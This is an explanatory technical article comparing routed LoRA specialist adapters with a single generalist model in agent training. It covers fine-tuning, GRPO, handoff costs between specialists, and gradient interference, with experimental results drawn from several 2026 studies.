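# Specialised adapters with routing versus one generalist model in agent training

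## What is being compared: one shared model or several adapters on a frozen base

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a search engine or code interpreter. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next step. Most developers want an agent to handle many kinds of work, such as answering research questions, repairing code and holding a conversation. They can train one model on all of these tasks, producing a generalist that uses the same weights for each. Or they can leave a pretrained base model unchanged, train a small set of extra weights (an adapter) for each kind of task, and have a router choose among the adapters while the agent runs. An adapter trained on only one kind of task is a specialist.

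A generalist is simpler to run, and what it learns from one task can help it with another, which is called transfer. Tasks that share weights can also harm one another during training, which is called interference. Specialists avoid this because each has its own weights, and a team can replace one without retraining the rest. But the system then has to choose a specialist for each input, and a wrong choice lowers performance. Some published experiments favour a generalist and others favour specialists, partly because researchers set up the comparison differently.

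### Training an agent

Suppose a user asks a research agent which Nordic capital raised its bus fares most over the past ten years, and whether passenger numbers fell. The agent plans by listing the capitals and deciding what to look up. It then searches for the transport authorities' reports, opens them and checks their figures against each other before writing the answer. The complete record of this run is called a trajectory. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_H, o_H, y), where a₁ is the first tool call, o₁ is the observation it returns, H is the number of calls and y is the final answer. The model picks each call based on the user's request, the list of available tools and everything that has happened so far. The paper's data set holds 30,395 trajectories, averaging about six tool calls and 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

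Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on recorded trajectories. Developers collect successful runs, often from a stronger model, and adjust the weights so that the model being trained becomes more likely to produce the same text. Zhu and You (2026), in *OpenTinker*, a system for training many adapters on one base model, give the agent's own words and tool calls a positive weight in the training objective and give user prompts and tool outputs a weight of zero. The model still reads the tool outputs as context, but it is not trained to predict them, since an agent never has to write a search result. In the bus-fare example, the model learns to write the search query but not the transport authority's report. Supervised fine-tuning can work well with one set of weights. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on their whole collection, its score on τ²-bench, a test of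 tool use, rose from 52.4 to 85.1.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, without examples to copy. A program or another model scores each outcome, and training makes the choices in better attempts more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024). The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three attempts out of eight succeed and success earns one point, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the tokens of each successful attempt get a weight of +1.29 and those of each failure −0.77. Older methods train a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group average. When all eight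 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence. The research agent in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) was fine-tuned on expert trajectories and later trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. It does all of its planning, searching and summarising with the same weights.

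### The adapter

The adapters in question are almost always LoRA adapters, short for low-rank adaptation, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds on top:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. B starts out as all zeros, so on the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

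If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, A and B hold 131,072 numbers each, 262,144 together, or about 1.6% of the number in W. But BA can alter W in at most 32 independent directions out of 4,096, and doubling the rank doubles both the number of parameters and this limit.

Many specialists take little storage when each is a small adapter. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model, would need about 354 gigabytes as one base and 100 adapters, against 35 terabytes as full copies. Their figure is near the low end because they used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix. Larger models with more adapted matrices need more storage. Mind Lab, the developer of *Macaron-V1* (2026), put four rank-16 adapters on a base model of 744 billion parameters. Each adapter has about 7.7 billion parameters, roughly 1% of the base.

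A server can add BA into W before use, which adds no time per token but limits that copy of the model to one adapter until the server subtracts BA again. Alternatively, it can keep the adapters separate, compute the shared part Wx for all current requests together, and then add each request's small correction. Zhu and You describe a design of the second kind, in which requests for different adapters can share one batch.

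### What gets an adapter of its own

Developers have divided the work among adapters in several ways. *Macaron-V1* divides it by domain, with one adapter each for chat, tool-using agent work, coding and user-interface generation. The system chooses an adapter once per user turn, so the whole bus-fare question would go to the agent adapter. A later request to plot the fares in Python would probably go to the coding adapter.

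Dividing adapters by role suits systems in which several agents cooperate. *GURU* (2026), a multi-agent system for engineering work, has a Planner that produces a sequence of actions and a Grounder that turns those actions into code an application can run. Each has its own rank-16 adapter on the same frozen 27-billion-parameter model, and each request goes to the adapter for its role.

The third way to divide adapters is by stage within a single task. In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave one research agent separate adapters for planning, searching and writing. On the bus-fare question, the planning adapter would list the capitals, the search adapter would find and check the fares, and the writing adapter would compose the answer. During training, each adapter reads the earlier part of the trajectory as context but learns only from its own stage and the call that ends it. The writing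 adapter therefore learns to continue from the point where another adapter stopped, which is called a handoff. Shi and colleagues kept finding and verifying evidence together in the search adapter because, when they tried to separate the two, small changes in the labelling rules moved the same operation from one stage to the other.

The adapters' roles don't have to be set in advance, however. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained four adapters on household tasks in a simulated home and had a small network learn which one to use at each step. They found that one adapter did most of the exploring and another most of the object handling, while the other two mainly covered navigation and recovery from mistakes.

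### Mixtures of experts

The phrase "mixture of experts" covers two things that are easy to confuse. In its usual sense it is a way of building a large model. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, explain the mechanism. A standard language model passes every token through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for the token at hand. The layer turns the scores into probabilities, runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities, and adds up their outputs with the probabilities as weights:

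y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Here x is the token's internal representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight. A layer with 16 experts and k = 2 has the capacity of all 16 but runs only two for each token. The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer, so two words in one sentence can go through different experts.

When developers build the mixture in from the start, the router and the experts learn together during pretraining. Nobody assigns the experts their roles, and usually no single block could be called the coding expert. A mixture assembled afterwards starts from specialists whose roles are already known. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, trained five adapters separately, for mathematics, commonsense questions, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. They then froze all five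 and trained only a router and a small extra adapter, with at most 1,000 examples per subject. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, did something similar, but their experts were complete feed-forward blocks, which are far larger than adapters.

The two kinds can also be nested. The smaller *Macaron-V1* model puts its four adapters on a 35-billion-parameter base that is itself a mixture of experts. A router built in at pretraining picks experts for each token, and a separate step picks an adapter for each user turn.

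### Four arrangements

Four arrangements recur in the research. The first trains on a uniform mixture, in which examples from all the tasks are shuffled together in fixed, usually equal, shares.

| Arrangement | What training changes | What the developer stores | What the system chooses at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist on a uniform mixture | One shared adapter, or all the weights of the base model | The base model and one adapter, or one full-size model | Nothing |
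| Specialists with a router | One adapter per domain, role or stage, and sometimes the router | One base model, all the adapters, and any separate router | An adapter for each request, stage, step or token |
| Experts joined in one mixture-of-experts model | Each expert separately, then the router | One larger model that contains every expert | One or more experts for each token |
| Specialists merged or distilled into one model | The specialists first; distillation then trains a single model to imitate them | One set of weights | Nothing |

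These categories overlap. Molavi and colleagues keep their specialists as frozen adapters, as a system with a router would, but the model selects among them internally for each token, as in a mixture of experts.

### How a comparison can mislead

Four adapters have four times as many trainable parameters as one adapter of the same rank, so specialists may do better because they have more parameters. Yang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, the household benchmark. Their four rank-32 adapters solved 93.8% of the test tasks, compared with 88.3% for one rank-32 adapter and 91.4% for one rank-128 adapter, which has as many parameters as the four together. The same reinforcement learning method without adapters solved 86.1%. The specialists' lead was therefore 5.5 points over the small single adapter and 2.4 points over the one of equal size. Mind Lab published no such test for *Macaron-V1*,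 so it presents interference as a reason for the design and not as a finding.

Setups with the same total adapter rank can apply different ranks to each token. Shi and colleagues gave their planning, search and writing adapters ranks of 32, 64 and 32, and compared them with a single adapter of rank 128. The specialists apply at most rank 64 to any token, while the single adapter applies rank 128 to every token. The three specialists also processed about twice as many tokens in training and used 1.96 times as much computation as the single adapter.

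Specialists also look better when they are compared with a weak generalist. Morrison and colleagues' joined model averaged 49.1 across seven categories, ahead of a generalist that they retrained on the same four domains, which averaged 47.8. However, that generalist had skipped mid-training, a stage of further pretraining on domain text that the mathematics and coding experts had gone through. A generalist that included this stage scored 50.5, higher than the joined model. Morrison and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because it requires the original pretraining checkpoint and a complete rerun for every update. That is a fair argument about practicality, but the stronger generalist is the better test of quality. The choice of generalist also matters in the work of Shi and colleagues. With a prescribed order of adapters, their specialists averaged 45.5% over eight research benchmarks,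 6.7 points above the single adapter but only 2.7 above a generalist with all its weights fine-tuned.

Small test sets make the scores noisy. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the version of the Shi system that chooses its own adapters scored 46.6% (48 of 103 correct), and the fully fine-tuned generalist scored 41.75% (43 of 103). Each score has a standard error of almost five points, so the gap could easily be luck. The average over all eight benchmarks has an error of about 1.1 points, so the 2.7-point lead there is suggestive but not conclusive.

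Training results also depend on the random seed, which determines such things as the starting values of A and the order of the examples. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration with three seeds, and the 86.1% baseline had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, about twice the specialists' lead over the adapter of equal size. Shi and colleagues used a single seed to test how much an agent forgets when it learns planning, searching and writing one after another. A shared rank-96 adapter lost 1.67% of accuracy on average, and three rank-32 adapters with trajectories assigned at random lost 1.12%. Shi and colleagues ran the training in all six orders of the three skills, but with only one seed it is impossible to tell how much of this small gap is due to chance.

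## Why separate specialists can win although one model could represent them all

A large enough model could write code like a coding specialist and search like a search specialist, so it is not obvious why training separate specialists would work better. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) examines the reasons in reinforcement learning. Its experiments use small control networks, mostly with two hidden layers of 256 units, and no language models.

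A policy gives a probability for each possible action in the current state. In these experiments, the policy works through a series of phases on a fixed timetable. Each phase has its own reward, and sometimes its own obstacles or conditions, and starts from the state in which the previous one ended. Loussouarn and colleagues compared a shared policy, which is one network that also receives the phase number and a clock, with specialists, one network per phase. They also tested a multi-head network, in which all phases share most of the weights but each has its own output layer.

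### What a shared policy can represent

Let π_m(a | s) be the probability that the specialist for phase m gives to action a in state s. A shared policy can copy the whole set of specialists if it treats the phase number as an instruction about which one to imitate:

π(a | s, m) = π_m(a | s)

The conversion also works in reverse, because fixing m in any shared policy gives a specialist for that phase. Both versions give every action the same probability in every state, so they earn the same expected reward. The best possible shared policy is therefore exactly as good as the best possible set of specialists. If one does better in practice, the difference must come from how well training finds a good policy.

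This equivalence assumes that the policy can be any function. Real networks are finite, and adapters are even more limited. A single rank-32 adapter cannot in general reproduce four different rank-32 adapters. But size does not seem to explain the results below, since wider and deeper shared networks failed to close the gap.

### Weighing the gain against the handoff

Suppose a phase lasts T steps. For the first L steps, the reward depends heavily on the state left by the previous phase. After that the phase settles, and the inherited state hardly matters. The fraction of the phase spent recovering is λ = L/T. (If training discounts later rewards, λ is the recovery period's share of the discounted total.)

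Let the shared policy earn an average of a_sh per step during recovery and b_sh per step once settled, and let the specialists earn a_sp and b_sp. The averages over the whole phase are:

shared policy: λa_sh + (1 − λ)b_sh

specialists: λa_sp + (1 − λ)b_sp

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the specialists' lead:

(1 − λ)(b_sp − b_sh) − λ(a_sh − a_sp) = (1 − λ)G − λK

Here G = b_sp − b_sh is the settled gain, the amount per step by which specialists do better once the phase has settled. K = a_sh − a_sp is the handoff cost, the amount per step by which they do worse while recovering. Specialists win the phase when

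(1 − λ)G > λK

With several phases, the total lead is the average of these differences, weighted by each phase's share of the time.

If G is positive, the condition is equivalent to T > L(1 + K/G). For example, if recovery takes 100 steps, G is 2 and K is 3, specialists need phases longer than 250 steps. In a 400-step phase they lead by an average of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 per step, and in a 200-step phase they trail by an average of 0.5. If G is zero or negative and handoffs reduce performance, no phase is long enough for specialists to lead.

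The formula is an identity, so it holds once both arrangements have been trained and measured. It is useful for planning only if a developer can estimate G, K and L beforehand. Loussouarn and colleagues suggest using short pilot runs to set upper and lower limits. If the resulting range for the lead includes zero, they favour a multi-head network, although the formula does not cover that option.

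Loussouarn and colleagues made such an estimate for two simulated high-altitude platforms that provide communications coverage to a region 300 kilometres wide. In each phase, two of the region's 25 cells are busy. The score per step is the number of users covered, minus a penalty for interference. A platform moves at most 3 kilometres per step in each horizontal direction, so it can reach any point within 100 steps. Users left over from the previous phase stay for only 5 to 25 steps on average. L is therefore about 100. They argued that G and K should be roughly equal, because a platform that misses a busy cell loses about as many users early in the phase as late. With K = G, the crossover should come at T = 2L = 200 steps.

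With 20 phases of 100 steps each, the shared policy scored 31.75 and the specialists 20.88. At 200 steps the specialists scored 31.90, slightly ahead of the shared policy. They scored 42.36 at 500 steps and 45.76 at 2,000. The multi-head network, their closest competitor, scored 34.15 and 33.16 at those lengths. The prediction was good for a rough argument, although four phase lengths are too few to locate the crossover precisely. The shared policy's score also fell as the phases grew longer, which suggests that G was growing, whereas the estimate assumes it is constant.

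A second task, in which the policy swings a pendulum to a target angle that changes with each phase, gave the same ordering with smaller margins. With ten phases and 5 million training steps, the shared policy led at 100 and 200 steps per phase, and the specialists led at 500.

### Dividing the training data

G is the amount by which the shared policy falls short of the best possible settled performance, minus the amount by which the specialist falls short of it. Anything that slows the specialist's learning therefore reduces G.

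The most direct cause is a lack of data. If training provides B steps of experience, the shared policy learns from all of them, while each of M specialists gets about B/M. If a specialist needs B₀ steps to come close to its best performance, the whole set needs about M × B₀.

To isolate this effect, Loussouarn and colleagues gave the pendulum ten identical phases, so specialising could not help. With 5 million steps in total, each specialist got 500,000. The specialists averaged −6.01 per step and the shared policy −1.37, where zero is perfect. The specialists came close to the shared policy with about 10 million total steps and matched it with 20 million. A stronger incentive to explore did not help them, which suggests that they lacked data rather than variety in their actions.

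The amount of data a specialist needs varies greatly between tasks. On the platform task with 20 phases of 500 steps, specialists trained for 250,000 steps each scored 43.33, while a shared policy trained for the same total of 5 million steps scored 26.16. Training the shared policy for 20 million steps raised its score only to 30.10. In a third task, navigating a grid with walls, the shared policy won every comparison on the grids with the most walls at 3 million steps in total, but specialists with a clock won at 1.5 million steps each. Those runs also differed in phase length and in whether the specialists had a clock, so the number of training steps may not explain the whole reversal.

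### How different the phases are

Loussouarn and colleagues measure heterogeneity, the difference between phases, by how much reward is lost in one phase by using the best policy for another. On the pendulum, they varied it by multiplying ten widely spaced target angles by a number h, so the targets coincide at h = 0 and keep their full spacing at h = 1. The total budget was 5 million steps, and the scores are averages over five random seeds.

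| h | Shared policy | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.370 | −6.007 |
| 0.25 | −2.185 | −5.107 |
| 0.5 | −3.977 | −3.977 |
| 0.75 | −2.666 | −2.614 |
| 1 | −1.685 | −1.596 |

The shared policy wins easily when the targets are close together, ties at h = 0.5 and loses narrowly at higher h. Much of its lead at low h comes from each specialist having only 500,000 steps of data. Changing h also moves the targets to angles that may be easier or harder to hold, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The specialists' small advantage at high h is fairly consistent. In separate runs with widely spaced targets and a million steps per specialist, they beat the shared policy in 19 of 20 matched runs, by between 0.12 and 0.24 per step on average.

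On the platform task, adding phases also made the shared policy's task more varied. Its score fell as the number of phases rose from 2 to 20, while the specialists' score stayed about the same. Loussouarn and colleagues then trained a single network to imitate 20 finished specialists. The specialists scored 46.72, the imitator 12.95, and a larger imitator 27.73. A shared policy could in principle match the specialists, but neither reinforcement learning nor imitation produced one.

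The specialists led the shared policy by about 14 points when the busy cells in consecutive phases were neighbours, and by about 10 when those cells were as far apart as possible. Greater distance should favour specialists because it makes the phases more different, but it should also favour sharing because it lengthens the journey after each handoff.

### When a specialist leaves the next phase unsolvable

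Each specialist in these experiments trains separately on only its own phase, usually from a fresh starting position, and gets no reward for leaving the next specialist in a good position. A shared policy trains on complete runs, so it can learn to give up some reward now for more later.

Loussouarn and colleagues tested this with a small two-phase task. In the first phase, an agent on a 9 by 9 grid can go to a goal worth 1 point or to a safe goal worth less. A wall then divides the grid, with the second phase's goal on the same side as the safe goal, so an agent that took the full point cannot reach the second goal. If the safe goal is worth 0.9, a greedy agent earns 1 point over both phases, while an agent that chooses the safe goal earns 1.9.

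At that value, the shared policy chose the safe goal in 96% of episodes, the multi-head network in 98%, and the independent specialists in 10%. The shared policy chose the safe goal more often as that goal's value rose from 0.3 to 0.9, which discounting can explain. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Giving up 0.1 points for that later reward is worthwhile, but giving up 0.7 is not.

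A companion experiment tested whether the inherited position caused the specialists' lower reward. With a closed wall, specialists earned 0.080 less per step than the shared policy. When the same trained specialists started the second phase from a cell with a path to the goal, they earned 0.006 more. With a gate opened in the wall, specialists led by 0.068 per step even when they inherited their position. They were already ahead in the first half of the phase there, so K was negative. The open-gate result therefore shows that recoverable handoffs can be harmless, but it is not an example of a settled gain making up for a loss at the handoff.

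Specialists can also train from the positions that other specialists leave them in. On the platform task with 500-step phases, this lowered their score from 46.35 to 36.69. The training changed where each specialist started, but still gave it no reward for the position in which it left the next specialist.

### What the quantities mean for a language-model agent

For the control policies, the current phase is always known, and a timetable decides when it ends. A language-model agent answering the bus-fare question has no timetable and must decide when it has searched enough. Developers can sometimes supply the phase labels, as *GURU* does by giving each adapter a fixed role. Yang and colleagues instead trained their router to find the boundaries from the reward. With a penalty for changing adapters and a gradual sharpening of the router's choices, it switched about 8 times per episode, compared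 with 45 times without them. The rule (1 − λ)G − λK has no term for choosing the wrong specialist, so it leaves out the losses from a learned router's mistakes. Dividing adapters by domain avoids some of this difficulty. If one adapter handles a whole request, there is no handoff inside the task, so λ is zero and specialists win whenever G is positive and the router chooses correctly.

The control networks start untrained, while adapters start from a pretrained base model that can already read, write and usually call tools. Each specialist therefore probably needs less data, but a single shared adapter has the same advantage, so the sign of G remains unclear. The closest control experiment trained one policy on all the phases, copied it into every specialist and continued training. On the platform task with 20 phases of 500 steps, this lowered the specialists' score from 46.37 to 13.44, possibly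 because the initial policy could not observe which phase it was in. A similar head start often helped in the grid task. LoRA specialists differ from both because their shared base stays frozen, so further training cannot erase its pretrained knowledge.

For an agent, G would be the difference in quality between a stage's own adapter and a shared one, given the same input text. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a searcher and an answer writer, with either one shared LoRA adapter or a separate adapter for each. Separate adapters raised the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering benchmarks from 38.5% to 39.8% on one base model and from 45.2% to 46.6% on another. On the second model, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate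 ones later overtook it. This is expected from the data budget, since B/M matters most when B is small.

A measured G can also come from a training setting. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a system in which three copies of a model solve a mathematics problem and an aggregator produces the final answer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, separate adapters for the two roles scored 50.9% and a shared adapter scored 46.5%. The loss was averaged within each output, so the aggregator's short answers influenced the shared weights disproportionately. After they reweighted the roles by output length, the shared adapter's best score was within noise of the separate adapters' score. They ran each setting only once, and the tasks involved no tools.

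K and L are harder to carry over, because an agent hands off text and files instead of a physical position. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured handoffs between whole models of different ability, which probably differ more than two adapters on the same base. Its main test used 500 software-repair tasks. Among the tasks that lasted long enough for a handoff, a weaker Claude model solved 60.7% alone and a stronger one 79.2%. When the weaker model started and the stronger one continued from the full record of its work, they solved 69.2%. The handoff therefore recovered only 47% of the stronger model's advantage, and the figure for a pair of GPT models was 36%.

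The stronger model did better when it received the edited files without the record, recovering 64% of its advantage in the Claude pair and 84% in the GPT pair. When the stronger model handed over to the weaker one, removing the record reduced quality. The weaker model also needed 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary in the Claude pair, and twice as many in the GPT pair. Those extra steps are the closest equivalent to a recovery time. A developer can therefore reduce K and L by changing what the next specialist reads, whereas a platform 200 kilometres from a busy cell has to fly there. The effect of a handoff also depends on the task. On 200 web-research questions, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8% of its advantage when it received the full record.

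An agent could fall into something like the grid trap if its searcher collected evidence that its writer could not use. Park and colleagues address this by rewarding the searcher only when a separate check finds the evidence sufficient and the writer does not decline to answer. The average score was 2.2 points lower when they rewarded the searcher for sufficient evidence alone, and 1.6 points lower when they rewarded it for the final answer. Both roles used the same weights in these tests, so the improvement came from the reward and not from specialisation. Separate adapters can learn from such rewards too. Yang and colleagues train their four adapters together on complete episodes, so an adapter can earn credit for what happens after another takes over. The specialists in the grid fell into the trap because they were trained alone, which separate weights do not require.

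## How tasks interfere when they train the same weights

A shared model can perform worse than specialists even with plenty of data, because every update for one task also changes the weights that the other tasks use. The effect on those tasks depends on their gradients. A task's gradient has one number per weight and points in the direction that increases the task's loss (its measure of error) fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

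### What one update does to another task

Suppose tasks j and k train the same weights ω, with losses L_j and L_k and gradients g_j and g_k. A step of size η on task k moves the weights to ω − ηg_k. For a small move, the change in a loss is close to its gradient multiplied by the move, so

L_j(ω − ηg_k) − L_j(ω) ≈ −η g_j·g_k

The dot product g_j·g_k multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the products. If it is positive, the step on task k also lowers task j's loss, which is transfer. If it is negative, the step raises task j's loss, which is gradient conflict. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles and the step doesn't change task j's loss. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on those lengths.

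Suppose a model has two weights and a step size of 0.01, and the gradients are (3, 1) for task 1 and (−2, 2) for task 2. Their dot product is −6 + 2 = −4, and their cosine similarity is −0.45. A step on task 1 lowers its own loss by about 0.10, while a step on task 2 raises task 1's loss by about 0.04. A third task with the gradient (−1, 3) has a dot product of −3 + 3 = 0 with task 1, so a step on task 3 doesn't change task 1's loss, to first order.

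Mixed training follows the average of the tasks' gradients. For tasks 1 and 2 the average is (0.5, 1.5), and a step along it lowers task 1's loss by 0.03 and task 2's by 0.02. Without the conflict between their gradients, the losses would fall by 0.05 and 0.04. Conflict can raise a task's loss when the other task's gradient is much larger. If task 2's gradient were five times as long, the average would be (−3.5, 5.5), and a step would raise task 1's loss by 0.05. For tasks 1 and 3 the average is (1, 2), and a step lowers each loss by 0.05, half as much as a step on that task alone would.

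With M tasks in equal shares, task j's loss changes by approximately

−(η/M)(‖g_j‖² + Σ g_j·g_k), summed over the other tasks k

The shared update harms task j only if the conflicts add up to more than the task's own term, ‖g_j‖².

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A shared model can fall short for at least four reasons, and each leaves a different trace in the measurements.

| Cause | What happens | What to measure |
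|---|---|---|
| Opposed gradients | The average update raises some task's loss | The dot product of each task's gradient with the average gradient |
| Dilution | The gradients are nearly unrelated, so each task gets a small share of every step | Cosine similarity between pairs of tasks (near 0) and with the average (near 1/√M) |
| Dominance | One task supplies most of the tokens or the largest gradients, or settles first and pulls the others along | Each task's share of tokens, gradient length and randomness of choices, and whether reweighting helps the neglected tasks |
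| Overwriting | Later training undoes a skill that has dropped out of the data | The score on the earlier skill before and after the later training |

If M task gradients have the same length and are at right angles to one another, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, and its cosine similarity with each is 1/√M. That is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty.

Training on one task can overwrite another even when their gradients don't conflict. Once a model has learned a task well, that task's gradient is close to zero, and so is its dot product with any other task's gradient. The approximation above then predicts almost no change in the learned task's loss, but it leaves out the curvature of that loss. Suppose the loss is 2w² in a single weight w, and the model starts at the minimum, w = 0. One step of 0.1 on another task raises the loss only to 0.02, but ten such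 steps in the same direction raise it to 2.

### Evidence for dilution

Loussouarn and colleagues measured these quantities for their shared policy on the platform task, in which two airborne platforms follow busy areas that change with each phase. Each phase lasts 500 steps, and the averages below are over five random seeds.

| Number of phases | Cosine with the average gradient | Value if all gradients were at right angles | Average cosine between two phases | Pairs with a negative cosine |
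|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.707 | −0.053 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.447 | −0.012 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.316 | 0.000 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.002 | 49% |

The cosine with the average gradient falls from 0.675 to 0.195, close to the value predicted for gradients at right angles, though unequal gradient lengths push it slightly lower. About half of the gradient pairs conflict, but the positive and negative pairs cancel out, and the average update works against at most 2% of the phases. Loussouarn and colleagues therefore attribute the shared policy's difficulty to dilution and rule out destructive conflict.

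Larger networks did not solve the problem. With 20 phases, the shared policy scored 27.06 and the specialists scored 42.34. Doubling the width of the shared policy's layers lowered its score to 24.27. Four hidden layers gave 29.51, six gave 29.04 and eight gave 23.30. The specialists had far more parameters in total, and deep networks are hard to train with reinforcement learning, but these results still make a simple shortage of parameters an unlikely explanation.

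Dilution doesn't fully explain the interference either. With 20 unrelated tasks, a shared model makes one-twentieth of the usual progress on each task per step, but a specialist trained from the same total budget gets only one-twentieth of the steps. To first order, the two should make equal progress, and a shared policy should catch up with extra training. Yet the shared policy on the platform task improved little with four times as much training.

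The measurements could also make the phases look less related than they are. Loussouarn and colleagues estimated each phase's gradient from 1,024 steps of experience, and the noise in such estimates is mostly independent between phases, which pulls every measured cosine towards zero. Their data are good evidence against strong conflict but weaker evidence that the true gradients are at right angles.

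### Mixed reinforcement learning against separate specialists

Two studies of larger models report that mixing tasks in reinforcement learning lowers performance, and both attribute the loss to gradient conflict. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which pick the better of two responses and can then score other models during training. They collected about 74,000 pairs of responses, split almost equally among mathematics, code and safety. For each of two 7-billion-parameter base models, they trained one specialist per domain and one generalist on the shuffled mixture. All the training used GRPO with a reward for picking the better response.

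Across 16 sets of test questions, the specialists averaged 77.4% and the generalist 71.5% with one base model. With the other, the specialists averaged 75.1% and the generalist 72.7%, but the generalist beat the safety specialist on three of the six safety tests. The specialists' averages apply only if the right specialist judges every question.

Su and colleagues also added the domains one at a time, using the second base model and four test sets per domain. Training on mathematics raised the code score from the base model's 62.9% to 68.6% but lowered the safety score from 59.9% to 56.3%. After training on both mathematics and code, the model scored 84.7% on mathematics and 55.7% on safety. Adding safety data raised the safety score to 75.2% but lowered the mathematics score to 81.8%, which they call a see-saw effect.

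The three-point drop in mathematics is uncertain. Two of the four mathematics tests have only 90 and 183 questions, so the average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The model trained only on mathematics in this series scored 83.9%, while the mathematics specialist in the main comparison scored 86.9%, a difference as large as the drop. The overall gap between specialists and generalist is better supported because it rests on more tests and appears with both base models. But the evidence for gradient conflict here consists only of accuracy scores, and dominance by one domain could produce the same pattern.

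One domain could have dominated training. When Su and colleagues later trained a single model to imitate the three specialists, they drew equal numbers of prompts from each domain, but the mathematics judgments were much longer and supplied 63% of the tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Giving each domain equal weight raised the code score from 70.4% to 73.9% and the safety score from 76.1% to 78.6%, and left mathematics almost unchanged. These figures come from distillation, so they show only that the same data could produce such an imbalance in reinforcement learning.

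Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. They trained separate specialists for perception, for reading text and charts, for symbolic reasoning and for reasoning across several images, and tested each skill on two benchmarks. The average score was 73.2 when they used the matching specialist for each benchmark, compared with 69.3 for the model trained on the mixture and 67.3 for the untrained base model.

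Something in the mixed run damaged abilities that the base model already had, so the problem was more than training spread thinly. On a test of visual puzzles, the base model scored 46.4 and the mixed model 40.1. On one of the multi-image tests, they scored 72.9 and 67.8. The perception specialist, which had no training in either skill, beat the mixed model on both tests. A conflict between tasks could have caused the damage, but so could a poorly tuned reward.

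Xiong and colleagues computed a gradient for each of the four skills at several points in the mixed run and found recurring negative cosines between several pairs. On its own this is weak evidence of interference, since about half of the pairs in the platform task were negative too, and the average update still helped almost every phase. They also compared the change in the weights between checkpoints with the direction that would bring the mixed model closer to each specialist. The two were only weakly aligned, and sometimes opposed. This is a better test because it uses the combined update. But a model can improve at a skill without becoming more like one particular specialist, so poor alignment does not prove that the skill got worse.

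In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found mostly positive cosines between the gradients of different skills. They trained one rank-96 adapter on planning, searching and writing together and measured the gradients at ten points. The gradients' lengths drifted apart, however, and writing had the smallest after the first measurement. This suggests that some skills dominate the shared updates rather than conflict with the others. The three skills come from the same research tasks, so they probably have more in common than mathematics and safety do.

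### Learning one skill after another

The same three skills did interfere when Shi and colleagues taught them in sequence. They used a frozen 32-billion-parameter base model, 384 training trajectories and 96 updates per skill, and tried all six orders. On 168 trajectories held back from training, they measured how often the model's most likely next token matched the recorded one, given the correct text up to that point. This does not measure whether an agent completes its task.

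They compared four arrangements: a shared adapter of rank 32, a shared adapter of rank 96, three rank-32 adapters with one per skill, and three rank-32 adapters trained on a random mixture of skills. The rank-96 adapter has as many parameters as the three small ones together. The table shows how many points of accuracy each skill lost during later training, with the share of the original gain in brackets.

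| Arrangement | Planning | Searching | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter, rank 32 | 1.67 (12%) | 1.57 (23%) | 1.41 (46%) |
| One shared adapter, rank 96 | 1.82 (13%) | 1.68 (25%) | 1.50 (49%) |
| Three adapters, random assignment | 1.32 (10%) | 0.96 (16%) | 1.09 (42%) |
| Three adapters, one per skill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

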